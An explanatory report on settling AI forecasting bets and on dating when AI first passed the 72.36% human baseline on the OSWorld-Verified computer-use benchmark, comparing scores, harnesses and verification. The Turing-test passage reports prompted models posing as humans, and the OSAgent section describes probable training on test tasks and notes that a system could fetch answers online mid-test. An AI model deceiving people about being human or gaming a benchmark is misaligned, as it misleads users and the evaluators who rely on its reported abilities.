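The adjudicator matters most when the other parts fail. ARC Prize acts as its own adjudicator, deciding on awards at its sole discretion, and can give more or fewer of them according to the "spirit of the prize". A market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the decision to agreement among unnamed "industry experts". One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that such experts are biased and that the market's creator hadn't defined what would count. *hurtling through 2026* uses AI models to judge whether predictions have come true. This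 is cheap and quick, but it would be a strange way to settle a bet on those models' own abilities unless both sides agreed to it.

### The letter of a rule and its intent

People who favour judging by the literal wording point out that the wording is the only thing both sides agreed to. Each side can remember the purpose differently afterwards, usually in its own favour. Christiano preferred the precise version of the IMO bet for this reason. A literal rule also lets outsiders work out the answer without guessing what an adjudicator will think.

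The argument for resolving questions by their intent is that nobody can foresee everything when writing them. The Loebner criterion was not meant to test whether a contest would survive, and Yudkowsky wanted to predict what AI could do, not whether a company would publish its code. A strictly literal reading also rewards people for studying the wording rather than the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, complains that prediction markets are always catching people out by "gaming resolution criteria". If traders expect this, a market's price partly reflects loopholes and is less useful to someone who wants to know about AI.

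The Kurzweil bet could raise the same issue. In the discussion of the Manifold market *AGI When?*, one trader argues that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms even if AI is intelligent enough, though Kapor might still concede. Jones and Bergen's experiment suggests that deception is less of an obstacle than the trader thinks, since a prompt was enough to make ordinary models pose as people. However, fooling a suspicious judge for two hours would be much harder than doing so for 15 minutes.

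Their experiment also raises a doubt about what the test measures. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. A very capable AI might therefore fail because it knows too much, which is probably not what Turing intended.

Kurzweil's rules handle this conflict well. Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either is unavailable, but only if a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of identifying human-level intelligence. This seems better than allowing no changes or allowing any change, provided that changes come before the test, because once the judges have voted, each side knows which reading of Turing's intent would win it the money.

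## Finding the date step by step for OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether AI systems can do everyday tasks on a computer. Published sources support at least four answers to the question of when AI first reached the human level on it: October 2025, December 2025, February 2026 and March 2026. Working out a date that stands up to checking takes six steps:

1. Fix the human score that a system has to reach.
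2. Choose a version of the test.
3. Decide which systems count and which event to date.
4. Collect the results near or above the human score.
5. Check how the developer got each result and whether anyone confirmed it.
6. State the date together with the conditions it depends on.

It is best to finish the first three steps before looking at any results, because knowing the results makes it easy to pick rules that favour a particular system.

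### Where the 72.36% human score comes from

*OSWORLD*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, introduced the benchmark in 2024. The benchmark has 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after every attempt. The machine runs Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. One task is to delete all the cookies Amazon has saved, and another is to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. When the test-taker finishes, a script checks the computer to see whether, for example, the cookies are gone.

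Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to report that. A program that reported every task as impossible would therefore score 8.1%, more than most of the models in the paper. The best model scored 12.24%.

The human testers were university students majoring in computer science. They had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or used the software. Half of the tasks took them less than about 112 seconds, though many took 15 minutes or more. They completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly.

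Xie and colleagues give this result as a percentage, but it matches 267 of 369 tasks exactly. The scores for the five groups of tasks also match whole numbers, which add up to 267: 18 of 24 operating-system tasks, 84 of 117 office tasks, 55 of 78 everyday tasks, 36 of 49 professional tasks and 74 of 101 tasks that involve several programs. The human score therefore seems to come from one right-or-wrong result per task.

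Unlike the students, AI systems can get partial credit for a task. This small advantage matters when a system leads by less than one task.

The human score of 72.36% reflects the performance of capable newcomers rather than experienced users. The same kind of test on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, gave a human score of 88%. Someone who works in LibreOffice every day would probably score above 72% on OSWorld. But 72.36% is the only human score that developers use for OSWorld, so it is the natural threshold.

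### Which version of the test to use

XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains OSWorld, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 reported problems (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Websites had changed or started to block automated visitors, some instructions had several reasonable meanings, and some scripts rejected correct work. In one task, the test-taker has to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An answer should count whether or not the blank line between them is also double-spaced.

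XLANG Lab reports that it mostly changed the scoring scripts and rewrote instructions only when it had to. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that most of the instructions changed.

XLANG Lab later changed another 10% of the instructions, but Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the test-taker has to find rental cars for two dates at Boston's airport, but the script also requires a time of noon on both days, which the instruction doesn't mention. Another 10% or so of the tasks rely on live websites, so a redesigned page can make a task harder or impossible. Websites that block bots cause trouble only for AI systems.

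No one appears to have tested people on the corrected tasks. When XLANG Lab released them, it compared the new machine scores with "~72% from our original study". OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 takes its human score from the 2024 paper, and Epoch AI uses the same figure. A related dataset, OSWorld-Human, describes how people solve the tasks but doesn't remeasure how often they succeed.

A new human score would probably be higher, because some of the students' 102 failures must have come from faults that XLANG Lab has since fixed. If a quarter of those failures became successes, people would score 79.3%, and the first verified result above that level would be from April 2026. If half did, people would score 86.2%, and the date would be July 2026. Retesting people could therefore move the date by several months, although assuming that half the failures would become successes seems rather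 extreme.

The number of tasks varies too. Eight of the 369 use Google Drive and are hard to set up, so XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows developers to leave them out and run the other 361. The students' score on those 361 would be 71.7% (259/361) if they had solved all eight of the Google Drive tasks, and 74.0% (267/361) if they had solved none. A system that scores 72.6% on the shorter version might therefore be above or below the students on the same tasks.

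Almost every recent result uses OSWorld-Verified, so the question has to be about that version. Because the published human score comes from an earlier version of the tasks, the accurate claim is that a system reached the *published* human score.

### Which systems and which event to count

The widest rule allows any combination of model and harness. A narrower rule allows only one attempt per task, as the students apparently had. The narrowest also requires the system to work through the screen, mouse and keyboard, without a separate tool for running code.

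The last condition matters because systems with a code tool score considerably higher. Epoch AI found that a test-taker can do about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, the window for typed commands, and that in another 30%, typed commands and short Python programs can replace much of the clicking. But the distinction between systems with and without a code tool isn't sharp, because a model without one can still open a terminal on the screen and type a program into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 use a terminal this way to install software for editing spreadsheets.

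The harness can also affect whether a model reaches the human score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official results of March 2026, about one task short of that score. Anthropic later reported 78.5% for the same model with a revised harness, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026), a table of published scores.

Training on the test tasks should disqualify a system if the claim is about ability. This rule is hard to enforce for OSWorld because all the tasks and their answer files are online. A system with internet access could download an answer during the test, though Epoch AI knew of no case of this.

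The default event to date is the announcement, because the dates on official results can be later than a model's release. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, but its official score is dated 1 August.

### The candidates

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' official results as they stood on 7 August 2026. Yutori, which makes AI agents itself, also publishes a digital fingerprint of the original file, so anyone with that file can check that it is the one Yutori copied. "Verified" usually means that the maintainers ran the system themselves, but it can also mean that a "trusted institution" sent them records of its own runs.

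The official results include two early scores above 72.36%, from Simular and Lenovo. Four other candidates appear only in their developers' own publications. The last column of the table shows each lead over the human score as a number of tasks, assuming a test of 361 tasks.

| System | Score | Date | Who reports it | Lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAgent (AGI, Inc.) | 76.26% | By 23 October 2025 | Developer | 14.1 |
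| Agent S (Simular) | 72.6% | 11 or 16 December 2025 | Maintainers and developer | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 72.7% | By 6 February 2026 | Developer | 1.2 |
| HIPPO Agent (Lenovo) | 74.5% | 25 February 2026 | Maintainers | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, rescored (OpenAI) | 74.0% | 5 March 2026 | Developer | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 75.0% | 5 March 2026 | Developer | 9.5 |

None of these scores ties with the human one, so the rule for ties doesn't matter here.

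### OSAgent's missing leaderboard entry

AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) announced that the company's OSAgent had scored 76.26% and outperformed humans. The company calculated this score as 274.52 out of 360. The 274.52 must include partial credit because it is not a whole number, and 360 is neither of the two task counts that XLANG Lab allows. Even if the nine missing tasks all counted as failures, the score would be 274.52/369, or 74.4%, which is still above the human score.

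The training is a bigger problem. AGI, Inc. trained the system on "hundreds of thousands of synthetic and OSWorld tasks", using scripts that checked the outcome of each attempt. OSWorld has no separate set of training tasks, so the training probably included the test tasks or close variants of them.

It would not take much memorisation to explain OSAgent's lead. Suppose the system had memorised a share c of the tasks and was exactly as good as the students on the rest. Its score would be

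c + (1 − c) × 72.36% = 76.26%

which gives c ≈ 14%, or about 51 tasks. If it had memorised more than that, it did worse than the students on the tasks it hadn't memorised.

OSAgent was on the official leaderboard for a time in October 2025, but the official results of August 2026 have no entry for it. It isn't clear whether the maintainers removed it because of the training, because they couldn't reproduce the score, or for some other reason. The removal alone doesn't prove that the score was wrong, but it does mean that the maintainers no longer endorse it. Together with the training, this seems enough to leave OSAgent out of any claim about ability, though a history of public claims should still mention it.

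### Simular's lead of less than one task

Simular (2025) announced on 16 December that its open-source harness, Agent S, had scored 72.6% and was the first system to pass the human level. The official results list the same score under 11 December. Agent S was the first only if OSAgent doesn't count.

The lead over people is 0.24 percentage points. On 361 tasks, that is

0.0024 × 361 ≈ 0.87 tasks

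The standard error of a score at this level is about 2.3 points, roughly ten times the lead. The 72.6% comes from a single run, and another run on the same tasks could easily give a lower score. When Agent S made only one attempt per task with Claude Opus 4.5, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five runs.

Partial credit could also account for Agent S's whole lead over the students. The students' results apparently count only finished tasks. If Agent S got half marks on just two tasks, scoring it the same way would put it slightly below them.

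Agent S reached 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task, using both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and choosing the best. With Opus 4.5 and one attempt, it averaged 66.0%, well below the students. Making ten attempts is fair if the question is what AI can do at all. It is less fair in a comparison with people who got one try, and it doesn't suit all real work. A user can run the attempts on ten copies of a virtual machine and discard nine, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

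So Simular's claim is correct about the scores. The maintainers list its result, which is above 72.36%, and no earlier verified result exceeds that threshold. But the result is very weak evidence that Agent S was better than the students.

### The results of February and March 2026

The score for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly as close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a first-attempt success rate of 72.7%, averaged over five runs, with up to 100 actions per task. The averaging makes this result less dependent on luck than Simular's, and Anthropic didn't choose among attempts. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the official results don't include the model.

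According to Anthropic's list of corrections, the company changed every mention of "OSWorld" in the document to "OSWorld-Verified" on 6 February. Anyone who copied the score before then could have recorded it under the wrong version of the test. The correction also shows that the document was public by that day.

Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.5, has the first verified score above the human level with one attempt per task. It scored 74.5%, which is also above 74.0%, the highest the students' score could be on the 361-task version. This makes it much stronger evidence than Simular's result, although it received far less attention. The system could run code, which suits many of the tasks.

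OpenAI reported a score of 75.0% for GPT-5.4 when it announced the model. The announcement dates from about 5 March 2026, because in it OpenAI promised to keep an older model available for three more months, until 5 June. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, rose from 64.7% to 74.0% when it could see the screen at its original resolution. Better images alone therefore added 9.3 points and moved that model from below the human level to above it.

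Because the image setting was new, the 74.0% belongs in March together with GPT-5.4's score, not at the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points is only slightly more than one standard error. By the usual 95% standard, a system needs about 76.7% to be clearly above a fixed human score of 72.36%. The first verified score to meet that standard was 78.3%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved on 17 April 2026 using OpenAPA, a harness from the company Laiye. Allowing for error in the human score as well raises the threshold to about 78.6%, which H Company's Holo3 model passed three days later with 80.4%.

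Holo3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which scored 73.1%, are the first verified systems above the human level that had no separate code tool and made one attempt per task. Both are dated 20 April 2026. Holo3 was trained specifically to use computers, whereas Kimi K2.6 is a general model.

### Why other pages name different winners

Secondary pages leave out some of these results, which affects which system seems to have been first. Steel.dev's table, updated in October 2026, still includes OSAgent but not Simular's 72.6% or Lenovo's 74.5%, so a reader who sorted it by date would choose October 2025 as the date.

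LLM Stats, another site that collects scores, has separate pages for "OSWorld" and "OSWorld-Verified". Claude Opus 4.6 leads the first with 72.7%, and GPT-5.4 leads the second with 75.0%. The first page would put the date in February 2026 and the second in March 2026, but both scores come from OSWorld-Verified. LLM Stats also calls OSWorld-Verified a "subset" of OSWorld, but it is a corrected edition of the whole test.

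In 2026, Simular still described Agent S as the first system to reach the human level, but the chart in Stanford's 2026 AI Index showed AI below that level.

Any of these pages can lead to the wrong date even if all its scores are correct. A page that accurately lists the current leaders can be useless for finding the first system above a threshold, because it may leave out older results that later ones have beaten.

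### Where the test stands now

AI systems have since scored well above the published human score. By early August 2026, the best verified result was 90.2%, from a system by the company Intelligence Indeed that can run code. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without a code tool. Steel.dev lists a score of 86.1% that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3.8-Max.

There is probably little room left for improvement. If about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a perfect system might score only around 90%. The limit could be somewhat higher because some faulty scripts are too lenient. For example, one task is to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, but its script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

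Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *OSWorld2.0* that existing tests of computer use are no longer realistic or long enough to reveal the limits of the best agents. Their new version came out in June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial-credit scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, with different tool settings. With two separate benchmarks in use, "OSWorld" without a version number will become harder to interpret.

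### The dates and how to cite one

The table shows the first result found under each rule. All the rules use the published human score of 72.36%, and all except the first leave out OSAgent because of its training.

| Rule | First result that meets it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any public claim | OSAgent, 76.26% | By 23 October 2025 |
| Verified score, any number of attempts | Agent S, 72.6% | Announced 16 December 2025 |
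| One attempt per task, developer's own score allowed | Claude Opus 4.6, 72.7% | By 6 February 2026 |
| One attempt per task, verified score | HIPPO Agent, 74.5% | 25 February 2026 |
| Verified score clearly above 72.36% (95% standard) | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% | 17 April 2026 |
| One attempt per task, verified score, no code tool | Kimi K2.6, 73.1%, and Holo3, 80.4% | 20 April 2026 |

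December 2025 is the best choice for a general statement about when AI first reached the human score, because it rests on a verified result and doesn't require a special restriction on the harness. But the lead was so small that it would be more careful to chart an interval, from 16 December 2025 to 17 April 2026. For a comparison with a person who gets one try, 25 February 2026 is better.

Someone who wants to cite the December date could write:

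An AI system first scored above the published human baseline on OSWorld-Verified in December 2025, when Simular's Agent S achieved a verified 72.6%. The human baseline is 72.36%, so the lead was less than one task. Agent S reached its score by choosing among ten attempts per task. The human score comes from students who took the original 2024 version of OSWorld.
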